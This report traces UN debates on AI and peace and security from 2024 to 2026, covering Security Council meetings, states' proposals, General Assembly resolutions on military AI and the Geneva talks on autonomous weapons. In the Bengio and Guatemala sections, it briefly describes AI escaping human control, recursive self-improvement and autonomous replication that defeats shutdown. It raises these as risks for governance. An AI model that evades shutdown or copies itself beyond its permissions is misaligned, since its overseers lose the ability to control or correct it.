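The whole paragraph was removed after one member asked for its deletion. Members also objected three times to successive versions before a revised text passed without objection on 21 October, the day of the briefing. At one member's request, Switzerland removed references to humanitarian law, human rights law and the ethical use of technology, leaving a general reference to international law. Other requests led to new wording on the General Assembly's work and on sharing technology with poorer countries.

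Security Council Report does not name the member that objected to the reporting paragraph. Russia's speech that morning makes Russia a plausible candidate but does not prove that it objected.

The final text, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), has ten paragraphs and does not mention AI. Its only commitment comes at the end, where members express a "continued commitment to take into account scientific advances more systematically, where appropriate". They limit this to advances that affect international peace and security, and to action in line with the Council's mandate. The statement sets no date or budget and makes no official responsible for carrying it out, so even a member that thought the Council was already doing enough could accept it.

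Losing the annual briefing mattered because it would have brought the subject back to the Council every year, whoever held the presidency. Without it, another member had to choose the subject for a signature event or fit it into an informal meeting. The loss of information mattered less, because the Secretary-General was already reporting to the Assembly. He had published his latest report in July, and in September world leaders had asked him to continue. The Swiss request was modest compared with what the Council's climate campaigners had sought, since it would have created no special representative or new body.

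Still, Switzerland had obtained agreement from all 15 members, including Russia, that scientific advances could affect the Council's work. Two months after the Council adopted the statement, Japan repeated the idea in stronger terms. Its delegate said the Council "must systematically consider" the effects of science and technology, and left out the statement's qualifications. In March 2026, Security Council Report still counted the statement as the Council's only text devoted to technology as a subject in itself.

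### The American meeting of December 2024

Japan said this at the Council's second formal meeting on AI, which the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired on 19 December 2024. The verbatim record is the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

The largest change since July 2023 had happened in the General Assembly, which had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one led by the US and one by China. In September it had adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments committed to an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. A resolution on military AI had won 165 votes in the First Committee and was days from adoption by the full Assembly.

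Guterres recalled his earlier support for a new UN body, then urged governments to set up the panel and the dialogue quickly. The panel would assess research, and the dialogue would discuss policy. Neither would inspect anything, so the plans no longer included the part of his 2023 proposal that drew on the IAEA. He repeated his call for new rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. The American and Chinese presidents had moved towards what he wanted on nuclear weapons in November, when they agreed outside the UN that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

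The experts' views differed more than Clark's and Zeng's had. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, told members there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. He wanted governments to remove differences in regulation that might hold back freely available models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University asked for large public investment and an international AI research institute, which would also set norms for responsible development.

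Russia now made a new argument, based on the Assembly's progress. In 2023 Polyanskiy had doubted that AI was yet connected to peace and security. Now Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, said that the Council was the wrong platform for the subject because AI was a global issue. He said that world leaders had outlined in September how the UN would deal with it, and that "the Security Council is not part of that infrastructure". He also considered it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that used AI.

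China again did not contest the meeting. Fu Cong, its ambassador, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and attacked attempts by small groups of countries to impose their rules on others. He did not repeat Zhang's suggestion that the Council study AI in conflicts.

Some elected members had become more specific about what the Council should do. Slovenia wanted it to deal with AI within its existing mandates and in particular conflicts, and cited reports that AI was helping to choose targets in densely populated parts of Gaza. This avoided an argument over whether AI as a whole was a threat to peace. Switzerland wanted the Council to state its own view on how governments should manage AI. Guyana asked it to consider how to advance the recommendations made at the meeting.

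Others still directed their main requests elsewhere. Algeria called for a binding framework to prevent illegal military uses of AI, and Mozambique called for binding standards on its use in armed conflict. Ecuador went further and raised the possibility of an international body to regulate the physical products behind AI, which would presumably include advanced chips, but it did not say that the Council should create this body.

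Blinken made the strongest claim for the Council. He compared AI with terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, threats the Council had adapted to before. He said its members should use their collective power "to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". In 2023 the US had only welcomed more discussion of when and how to act. But Blinken did not present a draft resolution, and he left office a month later with the rest of the Biden administration.

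## What states asked of the Council in 2025

Council members and invited experts made almost all the statements at the first two formal meetings on AI. South Korea opened the third to other UN members, and more than 70 governments spoke between 24 and 26 September 2025, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

Some states had discussed the Council's role in April, at an Arria-formula meeting organised by Greece, France and South Korea. Its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea*, was to find "practical responses" by the UN and the Council to existing work on responsible AI. For the open debate in September, South Korea asked how the Council could use its tools and mandates against the most immediate dangers of misuse. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial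 Intelligence*, Council members already broadly agreed on AI's benefits and dangers but disagreed on what the Council should do about them.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the meeting. He said that the Council should "seek new collective responses" but did not propose a particular one, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript whose wording may differ slightly from the official record.

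### Bengio on agreements between rivals

António Guterres spent much of his opening speech on work outside the Council. He asked again for a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also urged governments to act on his recent report on military AI, in which he recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, spoke next. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. He said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He added that scientists did not know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions, and warned that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control".

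Governments that wanted to limit this danger together would each worry that the others were cheating. Bengio therefore said any agreement had to be verifiable, and researchers needed to develop the technology to check it, as they had for nuclear weapons. He mentioned work on software and hardware, and referred the Council to a brief by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers. Hardware methods might, for instance, show what a chip has been computing, which inspectors cannot learn by counting chips.

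Bengio's argument applies to any binding limit on frontier AI that the Council might adopt, since a government that cannot check on its rivals has a reason to reject the limit or break it in secret. He did not ask the Council to run these checks.

He also told members that he and about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had called that week for international red lines on AI. The second expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, talked mainly about access to AI. She wanted public money for research into smaller AI models, so that more countries could build their own.

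### The requests, by what they would create

Most governments asked the Council to uphold international law, keep humans in control of weapons or use AI in peacekeeping. The more specific requests were these:

| Would create | State | Request | Body addressed | Binding? | Standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Guatemala | Consider "establishing red lines" for three kinds of AI development | Council | Not specified | No body proposed |
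| Rules | Morocco | Consider "a similar approach" to resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors | Council | Yes, if it copied 1540 | Not specified |
| Rules | Poland | Lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict, and enforce limits on its use against humans | Council | Implied by "enforce" | No body proposed |
| Rules | Panama | Promote international standards and "independent auditing" of AI systems | Council | No | No body proposed |
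| Penalties | Lithuania | Impose "targeted sanctions" on those who misuse AI to threaten peace | Council | Yes | Not specified |
| A process | Fiji | Consider global governance "through an intergovernmental process", and map the risks | Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| An expert body | Burundi | Encourage "an international expert mechanism" on AI risks to peace and security | Council | No | Not specified |
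| A UN body | Cambodia | Establish a dedicated body on AI under the Secretary-General | Wider UN | Not specified | Not specified |
| Expert discussions | Mexico | Foster technical and legal forums to analyse specific risks | Council | No | Not specified |
| Regular information | Slovenia | Receive "regular briefings" from the Secretary-General, and put AI risks on the agenda | Council and Secretary-General | No | Regular, with no new body |
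| Regular information | Somalia | Support "regular monitoring and assessment of emerging AI threats" | Council | No | Regular, with no new body |
| Exchanges and crisis response | Singapore | Hold "regular exchanges", and possibly coordinate responses to AI incidents | Council | Not specified | Exchanges would be regular |
| A study | Sierra Leone | Carry out a "comprehensive global mapping and risk assessment" of AI in military and security use | Not specified | No | Continually updated |
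| UN-based governance | Pakistan | Anchor governance "in the legitimacy of the United Nations system", and prohibit uses without meaningful human control | UN and all states | The prohibition would be | No body proposed |
| A treaty | Ecuador | Agree a "legally binding international regulatory framework", particularly for military AI | All states | On states that join | Not specified |
| A treaty | Costa Rica | Negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons | All states | On states that join | No body proposed |

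Nobody presented a draft resolution, and no two governments asked the Council for the same new body. More than 100 UN members did not speak. Some of those that did had other reasons to be there. Kyrgyzstan and Australia, for example, both mentioned that they were running for Council seats. The speeches show that many governments want the Council to pay attention to AI, but they are weaker evidence of support for any one proposal.

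### Guatemala's red lines

On the second day, Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, said the Council could consider red lines for AI development that threatened international peace and security (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, second part). He gave three examples without defining them.

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself more capable, or designs a more capable successor, and the improved system then does the same. Each round could be faster than the last because a better system is doing the work. People might have little time to test one version before the next replaces it.

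Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there without a person's permission, so switching off the original would no longer stop the system.

Assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction means useful help with making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. For example, an AI system might correct the mistakes in a failed production method.

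The drafters of a red line would have to make a choice about each definition. Bengio had told the Council the day before that companies were starting to use AI to advance AI research. A ban on all such use would stop work that developers already do, while a narrower ban would have to specify how much of the process people must control. A red line on replication would have to specify whether a developer crosses it by building a system that can copy itself, or only if the system does so outside a test. A red line on weapons would have to distinguish dangerous help from the chemistry in a school textbook.

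The third red line is the closest to existing Council law. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw assistance to non-state actors who try to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, although its drafters did not have AI chatbots in mind. The other two red lines would be new and would mainly affect the few companies that build frontier AI.

Martínez did not say whether the Council should adopt the red lines as recommendations or as a binding decision, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. His suggestion was still unusual, because no other government named abilities of AI itself that the Council should rule out. Other governments that wanted firm limits mostly meant limits on weapons. The Holy See, for example, spoke of "inviolable boundaries" for technology that replaces human judgement over life and death.

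### Terrorists, companies and sanctions

Morocco suggested a law based on resolution 1540 that would require every government to pass legislation preventing terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring AI capabilities.

The approach has a political advantage because it would not restrict governments' own use of AI. China said in the same debate that the Council should pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminals and promote a joint response. Israel, which was wary of limits on military AI, also wanted states to work together to keep AI from terrorist groups.

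The new law would still be hard to draft. Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor could cover private AI companies as well as terrorist groups, so the new law would have to distinguish between them, perhaps by purpose or through licensing. Governments would also need to decide which capabilities to control. Customs officers cannot keep a model from a terrorist group once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

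Ukraine's foreign minister warned that Russia might share its battlefield experience of AI with North Korea or Iran, and was probably already doing so. He called for coordinated action against such transfers between governments, which this law would not cover.

Lithuania wanted the Council to punish misuse of AI with targeted sanctions, which are usually asset freezes and travel bans on named people or organisations. The Council can already impose these under Article 41 of the UN Charter, without a new treaty, but it would need evidence of who was responsible and agreement among the permanent members. Much of Lithuania's speech was about Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia could veto sanctions on itself.

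Malaysia asked the Council to study military AI, look into regulating it and punish its abuse. It accused Israel of using AI to target civilians in Gaza. Israel objected that some delegations had used the debate "to bluntly politicize this crucial issue" (United Nations transcript, part 3). The US has often vetoed drafts critical of Israel, so Malaysia's request would probably face a veto, like Lithuania's.

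### Singapore's three roles for the Council

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought the Council should do three things:

1. Explore how to use AI in its own work and across the UN, including in conflict prevention, peacekeeping mandates and humanitarian operations.
2. Serve as a platform where states build confidence and share experience and good practice, through regular exchanges like the debate itself.
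3. Take a broader view of what threatens peace, since an AI-related incident could cause misunderstandings between states and lead to war. He said that "we cannot rule out a role" for the Council in coordinating responses.

Many governments suggested, in some form, that the UN use AI in its own peace and security work. Guyana, for example, wanted AI to help detect sanctions evasion and ceasefire violations. The Council can arrange this through the mandates it already writes, without working out how AI should be governed, but this would not restrain anyone outside the UN.

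The second role would mainly require Council members willing to hold the meetings. Balakrishnan did not say how often the Council should meet or whether the meetings should produce anything.

The third role was the most original. If an AI system defending one country's computer networks mistakenly disabled part of a neighbour's electricity grid, the neighbour might take this for an attack and prepare to retaliate. The Council could call both governments to a meeting, hear an explanation, ask the Secretary-General to help establish the facts, and urge restraint. A permanent member could still veto an investigation or any penalty.

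Balakrishnan proposed no permanent arrangement for such a crisis, like a list of officials to call, so the Council would have to improvise. Singapore knew how useful such a list could be because it had just chaired the General Assembly's working group on cyber security, which had set one up.

He also worried that governments might come to rely on AI for decisions about deterrence. He said nuclear deterrence has depended on the assumption that the opponent is another human being, with inhibitions and "an instinctive value for life". He wanted the Council and the Assembly to work as partners and build on the First Committee's discussions of military AI. In 2026 Singapore went further and proposed a convention.

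### Regular briefings

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect peace and security. Less than a year earlier, Switzerland had sought a similar commitment on science in general, but it was dropped during negotiations over a presidential statement. Pirc Musar also wanted the Council's agenda to include AI risks, particularly those to civilians, aid and UN staff. In its account of the speech, Slovenia refers to regular "reports" and presents the request as joining earlier calls by others.

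The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls Slovenia's suggestion a possible practical way forward. It also argues that the Council needs a narrower focus, since speakers had raised subjects from disinformation to autonomous weapons. A briefing limited to countries and missions already on the agenda would provide that focus. The Secretary-General could give a first briefing whenever a Council president invited him. For regular briefings, the Council would have to agree on a mandate, or successive presidents would have to keep inviting him.

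Switzerland, Peru and Ecuador asked the Council to consider technology systematically. Somalia wanted the Council to support monitoring and early warning, and to champion guidelines for AI in peacekeeping and security operations. The guidelines would cover bias, privacy and the protection of vulnerable groups.

Latvia would begin a two-year term on the Council in January 2026, so it could act as a member as well as make requests. Its foreign minister, Baiba Braže, promised to "bring this matter forward as an urgent issue of peace and security". She did not commit Latvia to seeking a resolution, a committee or a particular kind of meeting.

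### New bodies and an intergovernmental process

Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, asked the Council to consider how the world should govern AI in peace and security "through an intergovernmental process". He also wanted a clear map of the risks. He may have wanted the Council to hold the negotiations itself or to encourage talks elsewhere. His later appeal for the Council to act "in an inclusive process" suggests talks that include governments beyond the Council's 15 members, but he did not say who would call them, what they would decide or when they would end. He limited the subject to peace and security, which would exclude most civilian uses of AI.

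Burundi asked the Council to encourage an expert mechanism, set up with UN agencies, research centres and governments. It would advise rather than negotiate. Because the Council would only encourage the mechanism, another part of the UN could create it, and the sponsors could avoid the old argument over whether the veto applies to new subsidiary organs.

Cambodia supported a body under the Secretary-General "to ensure effective governance", citing the *New Agenda for Peace* that Guterres published in 2023. Cambodia did not describe the body's powers. A research unit could easily operate under the Secretary-General, but a regulator would need authority that only governments can give.

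Mexico made a more cautious proposal, arguing that talk of responsible use was not enough while nobody could be certain how AI would behave. It wanted the Council to foster technical and legal discussions that did not duplicate work elsewhere, and to support human oversight. As an example, it cited the legal review that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to conduct when they develop or acquire a new weapon.

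Pakistan, an elected member until the end of 2026, wanted AI governance to be based in the UN system, but did not say that the Council should lead it. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, based his argument on that year's fighting with India. He said that, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, against another. He concluded that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves less time for diplomacy. He called for states to communicate about how AI affects nuclear risks and to commit to avoiding destabilising uses.

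India replied the next day by accusing "a country in our neighbourhood" of sponsoring terrorism for decades. Pakistan asked to speak again at the end of the third day and accused India of "reckless military adventurism". A regular Council exchange on AI would give countries in conflict another place for such arguments.

### Treaties outside the Council

Many of the firmest demands were for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica, Ecuador, Portugal and the Holy See all wanted one, but none asked the Council to negotiate it. The Holy See also called for an immediate moratorium. The Maldives proposed something similar for autonomous decisions to kill. It also proposed "battlefield black boxes", presumably devices that record what a weapon did so investigators can check whether it complied with the laws of war.

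Cordula Droege, the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, used historical examples to argue for a treaty. In the First World War, she said, promoters described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they described blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She thought the current claims for AI were no more reliable, because the most technologically advanced wars had not produced better outcomes for civilians. She also warned that officers might approve whatever targets a fast AI system recommended.

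Israel argued that AI could help armed forces comply with the laws of war, and advised caution about limits on developing or using AI. Thailand preferred to begin with non-binding guidelines, which it considered a practical way to build trust, but it did not reject rules.

Liechtenstein, whose speaker the automatic transcript labels as Lithuanian, pointed out that the Council can already refer situations to the International Criminal Court. A permanent member can veto a referral. Liechtenstein suggested that a report it had prepared on how the court's statute applies to cyber warfare could guide the Council when it considered referrals.

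### American, Russian and Chinese positions

None of the five permanent members asked the Council for a new rule or body. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said superintelligence was "on the horizon", but spoke mainly of safeguards, resilience and British research. France thought the Council had a specific role in preventing conflict and keeping peace, as long as it added to the work of other forums.

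Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, gave the bluntest refusal: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He argued that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stood in the way of progress. He said the US would instead export complete packages of American technology to its allies and trading partners.

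Nine months earlier, Antony Blinken had told the Council that it should help set and eventually enforce norms on AI. An American position that can change so completely after an election is a poor basis for a permanent institution.

Nobody in the debate asked the Council to take control of the world's advanced AI. Guatemala wanted to rule out three things, and Slovenia wanted briefings. Kratsios had a point about centralisation, since an agency with such control would be powerful and might be hard to hold to account. He also accepted that improper uses of AI could weaken deterrence and be destabilising, and he did not object to the Council discussing them. His speech therefore leaves room for information and perhaps for exchanges, but American support for red lines on self-improvement or replication is very unlikely.

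Russia's delegate said that a race to develop AI without enough regard for safety could threaten humanity's future, as an arms race could. But he did not see how AI as a general topic fitted the Council's mandate. He also complained that Western states were overrepresented among its 15 members and might use the Council to impose rules that protected their technological lead.

He thought discussion of cyber attacks that use AI belonged in the Global Mechanism, and discussion of military uses in the expert group in Geneva and the UN Disarmament Commission. These forums had not yet agreed on basic terminology, he said, so it was "at the very least premature" to move the subject to the Council.

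Russia's veto weakens its complaint about representation, because Western members could not impose a binding rule on AI over its objection. They could still use meetings and speeches to promote their own standards. Russia was particularly hostile to the summits on responsible military AI, which it said had excluded most developing countries. It asked members to distinguish its view of the Council from its view of the UN, whose coordinating role it supported. But the cyber mechanism and the Geneva group work by consensus, so Russia could block an agreement there too.

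China's position was harder to classify. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, called the Council's role in advancing AI governance and managing new security risks "indispensable", which was much stronger support for the Council as a forum than China's speech in December 2024 had offered. Yet his specific suggestions were limited to using AI in peacekeeping and responding to terrorists and criminals. He wanted major powers to be prudent with military AI and to prevent autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, but did not ask the Council to write rules for either. He welcomed the Assembly's new scientific panel and dialogue, promoted a global AI cooperation organisation that China had proposed, and criticised restrictions on technology exports.

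Some large developing countries also preferred the Assembly. Brazil said the Assembly "remains the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area". India wanted arms control discussed in inclusive forums and named the Disarmament Commission and the Assembly. It also warned against stigmatising technology or restricting access to it for development. Both countries have long sought permanent seats on the Council, so they have another reason to resist giving its current members new work.

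### The four-country statement of December 2025

Slovenia published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025) on 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year Council term. Slovenia had initiated the statement, which it made jointly with Denmark, Greece and France.

According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four governments recall the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and commit members to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". In UN language, this means keeping those implications under consideration. They also stress that the use of AI must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. They call AI an "enabler" of cyber, information and other threats, and urge governments and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address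 emerging risks".

The four governments take no direct position on how the world should govern AI. Their statement is not a Council text, so it creates no legal duty and cannot keep AI on the Council's agenda. Their promise to remain seized of the issue is a political commitment. Slovenia had only a few hours left on the Council to carry it out, while Denmark and Greece had another year and France has a permanent seat.

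No public explanation seems to exist for why only four members signed. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Those divisions explain why Slovenia did not get a presidential statement, which would have needed American and Russian agreement, but not why South Korea and the UK, which had each held a Council meeting on AI, did not sign a text open to any member. The four signatories were the only European Union members then on the Council. EU members there often make joint statements, so a simpler explanation may be that Slovenia looked for signatures only within that group.

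## AI in the General Assembly and in Geneva, 2024–2026

Brazil and India told the Council in September 2025 that rules on AI and on arms should be made in more inclusive forums, above all the General Assembly. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the Assembly adopted at least five resolutions on AI in weapons and warfare, most by very large majorities.

The UN discusses AI in several separate forums. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, discusses "AI in the military domain", meaning every military use of AI from logistics to targeting. Every UN member has one vote there, and a majority can pass a resolution. Discussion of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, takes place mainly in Geneva among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which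 any single party can block a decision. Two new bodies deal with civilian AI.

### Resolution 79/239 and the Secretary-General's report

The Netherlands and South Korea brought the first general resolution on military AI to the First Committee in autumn 2024. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, 165 states voted in favour and six abstained, including Belarus and Ethiopia. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239.

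In the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), states affirmed that international law applies throughout the "life cycle" of military AI, so it covers design and testing as well as use in battle. They also expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, and the spread of the technology to non-state actors. In practice, the resolution required the Secretary-General to collect and report on governments' views about military AI, excluding autonomous weapons.

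That exception kept the new work from overlapping with the talks in Geneva, though it is awkward in practice. Software that recommends a target to an officer falls under the new work, but the same software falls under the Geneva talks if an army puts it in a drone and lets the drone attack on its own.

António Guterres published his report on military AI, A/80/78, in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a survey in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 49 submissions to the report, only 31 of them from UN member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn replies from 73 states a year earlier. Most governments seem to have had little to say yet about military AI in general.

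Those that replied saw advantages in speed, accuracy, intelligence work and logistics. They worried about having less time for targeting decisions, losing human control, and a widening gap between strong and weak armies. Many wanted to regulate how armed forces use AI rather than the technology itself. They also named 11 priorities for future talks, from agreeing on definitions to making private companies comply with international law, but had not agreed on where to start.

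Guterres recommended steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI as a whole, meaning a separate forum open to every state. He did not say whether it would negotiate rules or only discuss them, or how long it would last. His report also recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN, such as a 2023 US political declaration, could fragment the field.

### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

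In their second resolution, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, rather than asking for such a process straight away. Companies, academics and campaigners could attend alongside governments, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, would write a factual summary for the First Committee. The Dutch delegate told the Committee that it was essential to stay "engaged, cooperative and forward looking", according to a United Nations transcript.

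The General Assembly adopted the draft, which 66 other states co-sponsored, as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. It also voted that day on autonomous weapons and on a Mexican proposal about AI in nuclear command systems.

| Resolution | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/62 (December 2024) | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 79/239 (December 2024) | AI in the military domain | 165–2–6 in committee | North Korea, Russia |
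| 80/57 (December 2025) | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| 80/58 (December 2025) | AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| Mexico's resolution (December 2025) | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, UK, US |

The US had voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and had not opposed the one on military AI. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably explains much of the shift on autonomous weapons, along with greater international tension and objections to particular wording. The votes are also consistent with Michael Kratsios's speech to the Council in September 2025, in which he rejected centralised control of AI. The American vote against 80/58 shows how little the administration was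 prepared to accept, since that resolution provided only for a three-day discussion and imposed no controls.

Mexico's resolution met much wider resistance. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded in it that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. All of the Council's permanent members but China voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a publication by disarmament campaigners, calls the opposition of nuclear-armed states a sign of "grave danger". That may be too strong, because the American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Mexico's wording went further, covering the whole network of systems around that decision. Still, the four rejected the broader demand even though the resolution was not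 binding.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchange was the first UN gathering devoted to military AI as a whole, and that the US stayed away.

Before the delegates met, American forces had already used a system called Maven to help find targets in Iran during the US and Israeli air strikes of February to April. Delegates heard about decision-support systems, which suggest courses of action to commanders. Many speakers feared that such tools would leave officers less time to think and let errors spread faster, killing civilians or unintentionally escalating a conflict. Some warned about connecting AI to nuclear command, and many insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

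Delegates' proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measure. Most participants agreed only that they should talk again, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months working out what the Assembly should do next.

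*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), presents the exchange as a possible start for a permanent forum that could bring the separate talks together. It argues that this is unlikely to be easy, because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to write norms jointly. The Assembly's cyber talks began similarly, with a request for governments' views, and took 27 years to produce a permanent body.

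### The First Committee in autumn 2026

The First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution in its autumn session. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), published on the South Korean government's website Korea.net, describes this as adoption by the UN. However, a committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which usually votes in December. The article also calls the text the UN's only resolution on military AI, although Mexico's is another.

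Korea.net lists "structured dialogue" among the topics of its report. The phrase suggests that the sponsors wanted something more regular than the June exchange, but it doesn't specify how often states would meet or whether they would negotiate anything. On 21 October ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) described a UN plan to address "dire concerns" about the technology. Given the timing, this was probably the same proposal. A dialogue would be a step towards the process Guterres recommended, but would fall well short of treaty talks.

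That autumn, 163 states supported the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number had barely changed in two years, and supporters had not yet persuaded the governments whose weapons the rules would restrict.

### The summits outside the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea had started with summits rather than resolutions, launching the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) meetings in The Hague in 2023. Seoul hosted the next one in 2024. About 60 states endorsed each summit's text. China endorsed the first but not the second. An independent commission of experts, set up through the summits, presented its recommendations during South Korea's Council debate in September 2025.

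The third summit, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers presented recommendations that included more detailed assessments of the risks of military AI. *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* (Ermert, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 80 states there signed. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the US or China.

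A summit text is quicker to produce than a UN one because it doesn't need consensus. Its drafters can choose the wording and leave each state to decide whether to sign. But Russia has criticized the summits for leaving out most developing countries, and after A Coruña their supporters could no longer claim that support was growing. The General Assembly resolution by the same two sponsors received almost five times as many votes as the A Coruña text had signatories, perhaps because it asked for less.

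### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to repeat that success. A group of governmental experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. For 2024–2026 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

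The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. By 2025 support was growing for a two-level structure, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war and restrict all others. States could not agree on which weapons belonged at which level, and Bruun and colleagues describe several disputes that made agreement harder.

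One dispute concerned the word "lethal" in the group's title. China, Israel, Russia and the US wanted to keep it. Most governments wanted to remove it, because the rules might otherwise not cover weapons that wound people or wreck buildings. As a compromise, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested keeping the word but adding that a weapon is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing anyone.

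States also disagreed about which functions define an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only systems that identify possible targets, select one and attack it. They argued that the rules might otherwise cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the UK replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that requiring both would make the definition too narrow.

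The chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" attracted more support, since most states accept that the control a weapon needs depends on where and how an army uses it. But Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing law already implicitly requires such control, while the US regarded it as useful guidance for obeying the law. The US therefore has a good reason to resist the wording, because in its view a new treaty would create a duty that Austria thinks mostly exists already and only needs spelling out.

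In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 parties that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. The 42 did not say whether the result should be legally binding. Others thought existing law was enough and wanted the experts to keep clarifying how it applies.

### The 2026 deadline

In his *New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres first proposed that governments conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the appeal in October 2023. "Setting clear international red lines will benefit all States", they wrote in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December.

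The General Assembly gradually gave autonomous weapons a place in New York as well. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) welcomed resolution 79/62 because it created a new forum to discuss them. The forum was limited to two days of consultations in May 2025, attended by 96 states, but delegates could discuss police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. These issues get little attention in Geneva because the CCW talks concentrate on the laws of war.

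Most governments still preferred the CCW talks in Geneva. In resolution 80/57, sponsored by Austria and about 30 other states, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations" but arranged no further meetings of its own. Supporters were waiting to see what the CCW's experts would produce before its Review Conference in November 2026.

The experts finished on 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes their text, which 128 countries accepted, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But in the same report, Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, accused the US, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that passages on human control and protection had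 been dropped from the text.

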